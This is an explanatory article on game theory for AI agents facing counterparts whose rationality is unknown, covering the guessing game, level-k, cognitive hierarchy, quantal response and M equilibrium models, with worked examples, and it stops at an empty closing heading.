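# How an AI agent should act when it does not know whether its counterparts reason rationally

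## Why an agent has to guess how well the other side reasons

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, usually on behalf of a user. When an agent bids in an auction, bargains over a price or settles a meeting time, the result depends partly on the choices of its counterparts, who may be people or other AI agents. The classical results of game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, describe players who reason without error and know that everyone else does too. People often play differently, and so do the language models that most current agents run on. An agent therefore has to act without knowing how well its counterparts reason, even though its best action can depend on it.

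Suppose a user enters an agent in a guessing game with 100 players and a prize of $100. All players name a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, without consulting one another. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average, and players who tie share it. Economists also call this game the beauty contest, after a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran it with groups of 15 to 18 people.

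The agent's best guess depends on how the other players reason. The textbook answer is 0, but Nagel's players averaged about 37 on their first try. Against similar players, the target of two-thirds of the average is near 25, and every guess from 1 to 49 beats 0, so 25 may be a good guess. But if the other 99 players are agents that all play 0, a guess of 25 makes the average 0.25 and the target 0.17. Those 99 players then share the prize, and the user gets nothing.

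The rules of the game don't determine which number the agent should send, so it needs a counterpart model, meaning a stated or implied belief about how the others choose. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on nearly this problem by having them play the guessing game against recorded human guesses and counting how often they win. Many models adjust their guesses to the opponents they expect. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) found that 21 of 28 models guessed lower against AI opponents than against humans, typically 0 instead of 20.

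### How the argument gets to 0

A strategy is a player's plan for what to do. In the guessing game it is a single number, but in a game with several moves it has to cover every situation in which the player might have to choose. The payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, here the prize money. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the others will do, so a player who expects an average of 37 should guess about 25. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

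The guessing game has only one equilibrium, in which everybody plays 0. Nagel proves this by contradiction. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which someone sometimes picks a positive number, and let k be the highest number anyone picks. Two-thirds of the average must be smaller than k, so a player who picks k could improve their chance of winning by going lower, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

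A second way to reach 0 shows what the players have to believe about each other. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never pays less, whatever the others do, and sometimes pays more. Since the average cannot exceed 100, the target cannot exceed 66.7, and 66.7 weakly dominates every guess above it. A careful player deletes those guesses. If all players delete them, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and the guesses above 44.4 become dominated too. After n rounds, the highest remaining guess is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ.

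| Round | Highest guess left | What the player needs to believe about the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | Nothing |
| 2 | 44.4 | They avoid dominated guesses |
| 3 | 29.6 | They also believe that everyone avoids dominated guesses |
| 4 | 19.8 | They also believe that everyone believes this |

Each further round adds another layer of belief about belief. With whole numbers, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, count eleven steps down to 0. The assumption that licenses all the steps at once is common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. (There is a technical wrinkle. The theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) says that players who are rational, and who commonly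 believe so, choose strategies that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. The guessing game needs weak dominance, so its players must also be cautious enough to drop a guess that could at best do equally well.)

The elimination stops early when one player doubts another. An agent that avoids dominated guesses itself, but thinks some of the others may not, can justify round 1 but not round 2. Its ceiling stays at 66.7, and how far below that it should guess depends on how many careless players it expects. An agent that trusts the others to avoid dominated guesses, but suspects that they do not trust one another, can justify round 2 but not round 3, so its ceiling is 44.4. This can happen even if every player is rational. Ignoring such doubts can lead an agent to a worse guess, since the best guess in Nagel's sessions was about 25, which round 4 eliminates.

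Even modest doubts move the answer a long way. Suppose a tenth of a large crowd guesses at random, averaging 50, while all the others know this and reason flawlessly. The flawless players need a number g that equals two-thirds of the overall average:

g = 2/3 × (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × g)

The solution is about 8.3. If half the crowd guesses at random, g rises to 25 and the overall average is 37.5, very close to the average Nagel observed. So an average near 37 is compatible with a crowd in which half the players reason perfectly. To find out whether they do, one has to look at the spread of individual guesses.

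### Four things "irrational" can mean

An agent learns little from being told that its counterpart is irrational, because "irrational" covers several conditions that lead to different predictions.

A counterpart may take only a few steps of reasoning. Suppose players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who assumes that the others guess at random expects an average of 50 and answers 33. A player who assumes that the others answer 33 answers 22. Two families of models, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, turn this idea into formulas, though researchers disagree about what the steps stand for. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) points out that a "level" can mean a limit on how far a player is able to think, or a belief that the other players do not think very far. Someone who guesses 22 may have run out of steps,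 or may see all the way to 0 and expect that hardly anyone else does. If both players learn that the room is full of game theorists, the one who saw the whole argument will lower the guess, while the one who ran out of steps cannot reason any further. Inability seems to be the less common explanation. In the experiment in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, at least 60% of subjects departed from common belief in rationality for reasons other than limited ability.

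A counterpart with a sensible view of the game can also choose noisily, sometimes taking a worse action through haste, a slip, or the random sampling by which a language model produces text. Quantal response models describe this kind of error, with mistakes becoming rarer the more payoff they lose. An agent that uses equilibrium as a forecast makes no allowance for noise. In 82% of the games in one dataset that *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) covers, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person took. Noise is easy to confuse with differences between types of player, and Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, distinguishes the two. Guesses scattered between 20 and 35 could come from one type of player who chooses noisily, or from two types who each choose precisely.

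A counterpart may also reason well and choose without error, but from a false picture of the other players. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-person guessing game, once against other students and once against two language models. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Those who guessed 0 cited the models' reasoning ability and, less predictably, their willingness to cooperate. Both models had in fact guessed 50. They were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which were already old when the experiment took place in 2024. The students' mistake was harmless because any guess below 50 wins against two players who both guess 50. A false belief hurts a player only when it changes which action looks best. To separate false or unsteady beliefs from unsteady choices, researchers have to record both. Friedman and Ward (2019) did this in *Stochastic Choice and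 Noisy Beliefs in Games* by recording subjects' actions and asking them what they expected the other player to do.

Finally, the counterpart may want something that the agent has left out of its payoffs. Teo's second game, a public goods game, is an example. Four players each hold 20 tokens, and every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Keeping a token is worth 1 to its owner and contributing it is worth 0.4, so in a single round contributing nothing strictly dominates every other choice. People still start by giving about half their tokens.

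Shallow reasoning cannot explain why a player who cares only about tokens would contribute. A strictly dominated strategy is not a best response to any belief about the others' independent choices, so neither a short chain of reasoning nor a false forecast would justify a contribution. Random mistakes are possible, but they would not lead people to give more when others give more, as many do. Fairness and a willingness to cooperate with cooperators explain this pattern much better.

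Agents and the people who build them are prone to mistake goals such as fairness for errors. The rules specify payoffs in money or tokens but usually leave out a counterpart's preference for fairness. An agent that infers its counterpart's payoffs from the rules alone will treat every sacrifice of money as a failure to maximise. It will then attribute that failure to weak reasoning, noise or false belief, because it has already ruled out the possibility that the counterpart values something besides money.

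Watching a counterpart for longer does not necessarily reveal how well it reasons. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour cannot be split uniquely into a goal and a way of pursuing it. A player who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice for it. Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem, so the observer has to assume something about what people want or how they err. Short encounters make the inference harder because, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences when the counterpart may have false beliefs or biases.

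This kind of misdiagnosis leads to bad offers. Suppose the agent proposes how to divide $100, and the counterpart can either accept or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The agent offers $10 and the counterpart refuses. The counterpart moves last, so it had no later moves to reason about. If the agent treats the refusal as a mistake, it will offer $10 again. If the counterpart objects to lopsided deals, it will refuse again, though it might have accepted $40.

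### Where equilibrium play protects the agent

In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent can play its equilibrium strategy without guessing how well its opponent reasons. John von Neumann proved that each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff, the value of the game, even against the worst possible opponent. These strategies are exactly the equilibrium ones, and all equilibria give a player the same average payoff, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) proves. The agent therefore does not have to worry about which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

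Matching pennies is the standard example. An agent and its opponent each show heads or tails, and the agent wins a dollar from the opponent if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. An agent that picks each side at random half the time breaks even on average against any opponent. This includes an opponent who shows heads 80% of the time, against whom the agent could average 60 cents a round by always showing heads. But an opponent who notices that the agent always shows heads can exploit it by switching to tails.

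An agent also does not need to model its counterpart in the guessing game when there are only two players. The target is always below the average of the two guesses, so the lower guess is always closer to it. Playing 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the counterpart does.

The guarantee does not hold outside this class. Coordination problems are the simplest case, because they often have more than one equilibrium. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a game with two equilibria in which each player has a cautious strategy that secures a payoff of 2. If the players cannot tell which equilibrium the other is aiming for and choose between the two strategies at random, they average 1.75. Perfect reasoning on both sides would not fix this, because the players lack a correct belief about each other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,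 common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium play.

The same problem is worse in bargaining. Suppose two sides each write down a claim on $100, and each is paid its claim only if the two claims add up to no more than $100. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium. If an agent claims $70 as its part of a 70–30 equilibrium, and its counterpart claims $50 as its part of a 50–50 one, both get nothing even though each played an equilibrium strategy.

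With more than two players, equilibrium play loses its guarantee even when the total payoff is fixed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) and *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) both show this by adding a dummy player to an arbitrary two-player game. The dummy has no moves and absorbs whatever the other two gain or lose, so the result is a three-player zero-sum game with all the difficulties of the original. Equilibrium play may still do well in such games.

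The 100-player guessing game has a fixed prize and a single equilibrium, so neither a failed deal nor a choice between equilibria can explain why an agent loses by guessing 0. In a two-player contest for a fixed prize, the agent gains whatever its counterpart loses through mistakes, but with many players, those mistakes move the target, and the prize goes to the player who predicted them.

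## Three models of limited reasoning: level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response

To predict its counterparts' mistakes, an agent needs a probability for each action they might take. Economists have three main models for this. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players choose the best action given what they expect others to do, but they underestimate how well the others reason. In quantal response models, players make errors when choosing, and in the equilibrium version they also know how often the others will err.

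### Level-k

A level-k model starts from an assumed player who does not think about the others at all, the level-0 player. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and plays the best response to that belief. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. If a(k) is the action of a level-k player and BR stands for best response, the rule is

a(k) = BR(a(k − 1))

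In the guessing game, analysts usually assume that level-0 players pick any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability, so a large crowd of them averages 50. Levels 1 and 2 then make the familiar guesses of 33.3 and 22.2, and level 3 takes two-thirds once more:

a(3) = 2/3 × 22.2 = 14.8

No level ever arrives at 0, though level 10 gets below 1. (The sums ignore the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which is tiny in a large group.)

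The rule gives one guess per level, but the agent faces many players, so it also needs to know how many are at each level. Suppose half are level 1 and half are level 2. The average is 27.8 and the winning number is 18.5, which is not the guess of any level. A level-5 player would guess 6.6 and lose to a level-2 player. In this model, players who take more steps do not necessarily forecast better, because each is certain that all the others stopped exactly one step earlier.

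### Cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced that certainty with players who know that others differ in how many steps they think ahead. A level-k player still overlooks everyone at level k or above, but knows the correct relative proportions of the levels below.

The model needs a distribution of levels, and Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level k is

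f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps of reasoning. The share of players at level k is τ/k times the share at level k−1, so this ratio falls as k rises. Camerer and colleagues motivate this by the limits of working memory, because a player at level k has to do all the calculations of the lower levels and then combine them.

A level-k player's belief about the share of players at a lower level h is that level's true share, scaled up so that the beliefs add to 1:

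g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

Take τ = 1.5, which Camerer and colleagues suggest as a default after fitting the model to nearly 100 games. The shares of levels 0, 1 and 2 are 22.3%, 33.5% and 25.1%. A level-1 player sees only level 0 and guesses 33.3, as before. A level-2 player sees levels 0 and 1, which together make up 55.8% of the population, so its beliefs are 22.3/55.8 = 0.4 and 33.5/55.8 = 0.6:

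expected average = 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40

guess = 2/3 × 40 = 26.7

A level-3 player sees the three lowest levels, which make up 80.9% of the population. Dividing each share by 80.9% gives beliefs of 0.276, 0.414 and 0.310:

expected average = 0.276 × 50 + 0.414 × 33.3 + 0.310 × 26.7 = 35.9

guess = 2/3 × 35.9 = 23.9

| Level | Share of players | Share the player overlooks | Guess in cognitive hierarchy | Guess in level-k |
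|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | – | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.5% | 77.7% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25.1% | 44.2% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 19.1% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

The average guess across the whole cognitive hierarchy population is 33.5, so the winning number is 22.3. The guesses in the fourth column approach 22.3 as the level rises, because higher-level players overlook fewer people. The level-k guesses drop below 22.3 and keep falling.

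The two models can differ more sharply in a market-entry game. Suppose a very large number of firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market, and entry is profitable only if at most 60% of them enter. Level-0 firms enter half the time. In a level-k model, a level-1 firm expects 50% entry and enters, a level-2 firm expects everyone to enter and stays out, and a level-3 firm expects an empty market and enters. Raising the limit to 90% changes none of these choices, so a level-k population with the shares in the table produces 59% entry in both markets.

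In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 firm expects 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 100% = 80% entry, so it stays out of the first market and enters the second. Once the remaining levels are included, total entry is 59% in the first market and 89% in the second. Both figures are close to capacity, even though no firm has correct beliefs about the others. Camerer and colleagues prefer their model to level-k partly for this reason, since actual entry rises smoothly with capacity.

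The cognitive hierarchy model makes the strange assumption that players are right about everyone at lower levels but unaware of anyone else at their own. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption as overconfidence. They also tried a version in which players recognise others at their own level. It is harder to solve, because each player's choice then depends on what others at the same level choose, and it fitted worse in the five datasets where they compared the two.

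As τ rises, the model's prediction approaches a Nash equilibrium if players can reach that equilibrium by finitely many rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies, but it does not approach one in every game. Once players at some level play their part of an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players at all higher levels do too.

### Quantal response

In both of these models, every player above level 0 takes the action that looks best, however small its advantage. A quantal response model makes better actions more likely but leaves some probability on all of them. The usual version is the logit formula:

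P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(λ × u(b))

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and λ is the precision. With λ = 0, all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a best response. Suppose two actions pay 10 and 8, and λ = 0.5. Then

P(first) = exp(5) / [exp(5) + exp(4)] = 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6) = 0.73

and the player makes the worse choice 27% of the time. If the second action paid only 2, the player would choose it less than 2% of the time.

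One way to derive the formula is to assume that a player sees each payoff with random noise added and picks the action whose payoff looks highest. If the noise is drawn independently for each payoff from one particular bell-like distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that the noise can come from limited rationality or from influences the observer cannot see, and that economists more often have the second in mind. A low fitted λ therefore does not show that a counterpart reasons badly.

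In a game, the payoffs in the formula depend on how often the other players err. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that players correctly anticipate one another's errors. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that if all players expect its choice probabilities and respond to them with the same kind of noise, they choose with exactly those probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that, in the logit version, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish.

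A lopsided version of matching pennies used by Goeree and colleagues shows how to find one. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let t be the probability that Row plays Top and r the probability that Column plays Right. Row's expected payoff is 10 − 9r from Top and 1 + r from Bottom, so Top's advantage is 9 − 10r. Similarly, Right's advantage for Column is 2t − 1.

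In the Nash equilibrium both advantages must be zero, because otherwise the players would not be willing to randomise. This gives t = 0.5 and r = 0.9. Row's prize of 10 does not affect how often Row plays Top, because Row's probabilities only have to keep Column indifferent. In experiments, though, people in Row's position play Top more than half the time.

The logit equilibrium has to satisfy two equations at once:

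t = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(9 − 10r)))

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2t − 1)))

With λ = 1, we can start from the guess that Column plays Right half the time. The first equation then gives t = 0.98, and putting that into the second gives r = 0.72. Repeating these steps gives t = 0.85, then r = 0.67, then t = 0.91. The changes shrink, and the values settle at t = 0.89 and r = 0.69. If Row expects Column to play Right 69% of the time, Row plays Top 89% of the time, and if Column expects Row to play Top 89% of the time, Column plays Right 69% of the time.

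Because players respond to one another's errors, noise can move behaviour far from equilibrium instead of scattering it around the equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues describe a game in which two sellers choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sells one unit, and the other must match that price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each seller always earns more by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is 60, whatever the fraction. But the fraction determines how much a seller loses by overpricing. If the rival charges 100, a seller who charges 99 earns 99, while one who charges 130 earns 80 if the fraction is 0.8 and only 20 if it is 0.2. When the fraction is 0.8, overpricing loses little, so sellers do it often, and this makes a higher price the best reply. Average prices in the experiment were 121 when the fraction was 0.8 and 68 when it was 0.2.

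Noisy choices can also help a group. Suppose several players each want someone to do a job that lowers the volunteer's payoff by 0.2 but raises everyone's by 0.8, including the volunteer's. In the Nash equilibrium in which all players volunteer with the same probability, they volunteer so much less often in larger groups that the chance of nobody volunteering rises from 6% with two players to 24% with 50. At the precision Goeree and colleagues report from an experiment, a quantal response player volunteers at least about 10% of the time, however large the group is. With 50 players, the chance that nobody volunteers is then below 1%.

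### λ depends on the units of payoff

The value of λ depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. If the payoffs are 10 and 8 dollars, a player with λ = 0.5 makes the better choice 73% of the time. If the same payoffs are written as 1,000 and 800 cents, λ = 0.5 would make the better choice practically certain, and λ has to be 0.005 to describe the same behaviour. An agent that takes a λ from a published experiment must therefore convert it to its own units. The average number of steps, τ, needs no conversion, because multiplying all payoffs by 100 does not change the best response.

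Even with units converted correctly, the logit formula may not describe how people respond to larger stakes. Multiplying all the stakes by ten has the same effect in the formula as multiplying λ by ten, so a player who picks $10 over $8 only 73% of the time would pick $100 over $80 more than 99.9% of the time. People may well take more care when more is at stake, but they may also make bigger errors with bigger sums. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey remark in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars.

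An alternative, the power rule, goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. It makes the probability of an action proportional to its payoff raised to the power λ, so only the ratio of payoffs matters. Both rules are set to give 73% in the first row of the table.

| Choice | Logit rule | Power rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10 or $8 | 73% | 73% |
| $100 or $80 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| $110 or $108 | 73% | 52% |

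The power rule works only for positive payoffs, and its predictions change when the player receives a fixed sum whatever they choose, which arguably should not matter. Goeree and colleagues cite lottery experiments in which choices did not become less noisy as the stakes rose from a few dollars to several hundred, which favours the power rule. An agent that has watched a counterpart haggle over small orders should therefore not rely on the logit formula to predict how noisy that counterpart's choices will be in a large deal.

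### Opposite assumptions can give nearly the same forecast

Camerer and colleagues compare the cognitive hierarchy model and quantal response equilibrium with Nash equilibrium, which requires players to best-respond and to have correct beliefs. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players above level 0 best-respond, but their beliefs need not be correct. In quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs but don't always best-respond.

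Models with such different assumptions can predict nearly the same behaviour. In the lopsided game above, under a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, every Row player at level 1 or above plays Top, since none of them expects Column to play Right as much as 90% of the time. Level-1 Column players expect Row to choose at random, so they are indifferent and randomise themselves, while higher levels play Right. Overall, Row plays Top 89% of the time and Column plays Right 72% of the time. The quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1 gave 89% and 69%. An observer who saw only these overall frequencies would need a great many rounds to tell the two populations apart.

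There are at least three ways to distinguish quantal response from cognitive hierarchy. One is to ask players what they expect, as Friedman and Ward did. In the quantal response equilibrium, all Row players expect 69% Right, whereas in the cognitive hierarchy those at levels 1 and 2 expect 50%. Another is to have the same people play several times without feedback. Most cognitive hierarchy players would repeat their choice, but quantal response players would sometimes switch. A third is to change the stakes. If all payoffs are ten times larger and the logit λ stays the same, the quantal response equilibrium moves to 61% Top and 90% Right, while the cognitive hierarchy forecast does not change.

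The distinction makes no difference to an agent choosing between Top and Bottom in this game, because Top is better as long as Column plays Right less than 90% of the time. The distinction matters if the agent must predict what happens when the stakes change.

### Hybrid models

People can have wrong beliefs and also make errors, so it is natural to combine the models. In quantal level-k, a level-k player still believes that everyone else is one level lower, but responds to that belief through the logit formula. In quantal cognitive hierarchy, the player responds in the same noisy way to a mixture of all lower levels.

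The solution of the lopsided game already contains a quantal level-k calculation. In the sequence 0.98, 0.72, 0.85, 0.67 and 0.91, the first number is a noisy response to random play, and each later number is a noisy response to the one before it. Players who stop after a few steps are quantal level-k players. In this game, the steps converge to the quantal response equilibrium if players keep going.

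The quantal cognitive hierarchy example uses τ = 1.5 and λ = 1. A level-1 Row player expects Column to choose at random and plays Top 98% of the time. A level-2 Column player expects Top with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.79 and plays Right 64% of the time. Adding up the levels gives the last row of this table.

| Model | Top and Right | Top and Right with stakes ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
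| Nash equilibrium | 50%, 90% | 50%, 90% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 89%, 72% | 89%, 72% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 89%, 69% | 61%, 90% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5, λ = 1 | 87%, 57% | 89%, 72% |

In the hybrid model, higher stakes remove players' mistakes in choosing but not their mistaken beliefs about each other, so play moves towards the ordinary cognitive hierarchy prediction rather than Nash equilibrium.

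Hybrids differ in the kind of noise they add. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), which fits such hybrids to language models, gives each level a fixed error rate and spreads the errors evenly over all actions that are not best responses. A disastrous mistake is then as likely as a trivial one, whereas the logit formula makes it less likely. Hybrids can also differ in what players believe about other players' noise. Camerer and colleagues mention a model in which each player has one precision and attributes another to the opponent. If the attributed precision is 0, the player expects random play and is therefore a noisy level-1 player.

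Hybrids are also useful outside simple laboratory games. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) applies a hybrid to two competing firms that choose both how much to produce and when to commit to it. But a hybrid needs at least one more parameter. Camerer and colleagues left noise out of their model because it improved the fit only a little in most of the games they studied.

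### Who decides what level 0 does?

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy predictions depend on how level-0 players behave, which the analyst has to assume. A guess of 22 comes from a level-2 player if level-0 players average 50, but from a level-1 player if they average 33. In the cognitive hierarchy version of the guessing game, every guess is proportional to the level-0 average, so raising that average from 50 to 60 raises the winning number from 22.3 to 26.8. An analyst who may change the level-0 assumption for each game can explain many results after seeing them.

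Camerer and colleagues call uniform random play by level-0 players a "placeholder assumption". The best defence of the assumption is to fix it before seeing any data and keep it the same across games, so that τ is the only free parameter. Because level-0 players take every action with some probability, a single odd choice by a real player does not rule out the model. Some conclusions also hold under other assumptions about level 0. For instance, level-1 players never take a weakly dominated action as long as level-0 players take every action with some probability.

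These replies are convincing for games with a short list of actions, but less so for negotiation in ordinary language, where a level-0 player has no agreed list of messages to choose from at random. A developer who uses a level-k model there has to decide what an unthinking opening offer looks like, and should check how much the agent's behaviour changes under other reasonable assumptions.

### Can quantal response explain anything?

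Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) raised a more fundamental objection to quantal response equilibrium. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, they proved that it can match any pattern of choices in any single game, provided that every action is sometimes chosen and the analyst is free to choose the distribution of the noise. Under those conditions, a good fit is not evidence for the theory.

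The trick works even for one person choosing between two options, worth 1 and 2. Suppose the better option has no noise, and the worse option has noise that is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. This noise averages zero, as the theory requires. But 90% of the time the worse option appears to be worth 3, so the person chooses it. The noise terms in this example are independent but have different distributions. Haile and colleagues show that the same thing is possible with noise terms that have identical distributions but depend on one another.

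The proof does not apply to the models people use most. If the noise terms are independent and come from the same distribution, the better option must be the more likely choice. The logit version with a single λ is stricter still. In the lopsided game, it allows only a curve from 50% Top and 50% Right, at λ = 0, to the Nash equilibrium. Haile and colleagues accept this and say their result is not a criticism of the idea itself. They object to treating a good fit as support for the theory without checking how much the added assumptions about noise rule out.

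Goeree and colleagues replied in the 2005 paper by restricting the choice probabilities directly. In what they call a regular quantal response equilibrium, each player's behaviour has to meet four conditions:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- If the expected payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
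- An action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

The fourth condition rules out most outcomes in the lopsided game. Suppose Row played Top less than half the time. Left would then be better for Column, so Column would play Right less than half the time. But that would make Top better for Row, so Row would play Top more than half the time, a contradiction. Row must therefore play Top at least half the time, which makes Right at least as likely as Left. Right also can't exceed 90%, because Bottom would then be better for Row, and Row would play Top less than half the time. These limits allow a fifth of all possible outcomes, and a population that plays Top 30% of the time would refute the theory whatever its λ. In a similar game, Goeree and colleagues find that only a sixth of the possible outcomes are allowed.

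The reply works only if we accept the fourth condition, which sensible people can violate. A buyer might know almost exactly what two offers are worth but have only a rough idea about a third. Even if the third is the worst on average, it will sometimes look like the best, while the middle offer almost never will, so the buyer will choose the worst offer more often than the middle one. Goeree and colleagues discuss an example of this kind, but add that they know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. Later work tightens the conditions. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* also requires symmetry across players and actions, which leaves a model narrower than regular quantal response but broader than logit.

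Haile and colleagues think the best tests use several games at once and hold the noise fixed while the payoffs change. Many experimental papers instead estimated a new λ for each set of payoffs. Some papers that held the noise fixed found that it did not carry over from one set of payoffs to another, perhaps partly because of the scale problem described above. If an agent's developer refits λ for every kind of deal, the model will describe past deals well, but that fit gives little reason to trust its forecast for a new kind.

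### M equilibrium

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2021) proposed an alternative that relies only on how players rank their actions, with no λ and no level-0 player. Players choose an action more often the better they believe it to be. Their beliefs can be wrong, but must rank the actions in the same order as the true expected payoffs. The model predicts a region of possible choices and a region of possible beliefs. Goeree and Louis call it a "meta theory" that connects several earlier models, and stress that data can still refute it.

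In the lopsided game, M equilibrium allows the same rectangle of choices as regular quantal response, with Top played at least half the time and Right between 50% and 90% of the time, but it restricts beliefs much less. In a quantal response equilibrium, Row has to expect Right exactly as often as Column plays it. In an M equilibrium, Row may expect any frequency up to 90%, including the 50% that a level-1 player expects, because all of these beliefs lead Row to conclude correctly that Top is better.

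M equilibrium is of little use for deciding whether a deal is worth entering, because an agent cannot work out from a region how much it stands to earn. But the agent's actions rank in the same order everywhere in the region, so an agent that only has to pick the best action can do so without estimating anything about its counterpart, unless the game has several M equilibria in which its actions rank differently.

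## Rules for choosing an action when the counterpart's reasoning is unknown

Even a good model of a counterpart can be wrong in a particular case, so the agent also needs a rule for how much to risk on it. Beard and Beil (1994) studied this decision with a simple game in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* Player A can take a safe option, which pays A 9.75 and ends the game, or let player B choose between two outcomes. One pays A 10 and the other pays A only 3, and B also earns more from the first.

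In a two-player game studied by Beard and Beil, player A can let player B make the final choice, and B only has to see which of two payoffs is larger. A should let B choose if A trusts B to pick the larger one. Across several versions of the game, Beard and Beil found that nearly all the B players who got to choose picked the outcome that paid them more, but that the A players were often unwilling to rely on them to do so.

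### How sure the agent has to be

Let p be the probability that B picks the better outcome. Handing over the choice is then worth 10p + 3(1 − p) to A, which is at least as much as the safe payoff if

p ≥ (safe − low) / (high − low) = (9.75 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 0.964

By taking the risk, A gains 0.25 if B chooses well and loses 6.75 if B doesn't, so A should take it only if fewer than one B in 28 chooses badly. If 95% of B players choose well, the risky option is worth 9.65 on average, which is less than the 9.75 A gets from the safe one. Some of the caution that Beard and Beil observed may therefore have been sensible, even though nearly everyone in B's position chose well.

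The threshold depends only on the agent's own payoffs, so the agent can calculate it before it knows anything about the counterpart. If A's payoff from the bad outcome were 9 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.75. If the payoff from the good outcome were 20 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.40, and A could let B choose even if B flipped a coin. Modelling the counterpart carefully is worth the effort only when the threshold lies within the range of p that the agent considers plausible.

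The counterpart's payoffs also affect p. If B follows the logit formula and gains 0.25 by choosing well, p reaches 0.964 only if the precision λ is at least 13.2. If B gained 2 by choosing well, a λ of 1.65 would be enough. So an agent has more reason to rely on a counterpart that would lose more by making a mistake. In the version of the game that Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn also used, B gets 3 if A takes the safe option.

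Willingness to rely on others also varies between groups. *Reliant Behavior in the United States and Japan* (Beard, Beil and Mataga, 2001) compared future businesspeople in the two countries and found that the Japanese could be less reliant, contrary to a common view. An agent in B's position should not assume that every A will trust it equally.

### Worst-case play and equilibrium play

The most cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst possible result is best. In the game above, that means taking the safe 9.75 however large p is. Equilibrium reasoning that starts from B's last move instead leads to taking the risk however small p is. Neither rule uses evidence about B.

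In two-player zero-sum games, the two rules agree. In rock-paper-scissors, as in matching pennies, an agent that randomises evenly is safe but gains nothing from a bad opponent. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, ran tournaments with the 25 entries from an international rock-paper-scissors programming competition. Of these, 24 tried to predict their opponents. The other played at random and came 20th, because the better predictors won a lot from the weaker ones.

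### Best response to one assumed type

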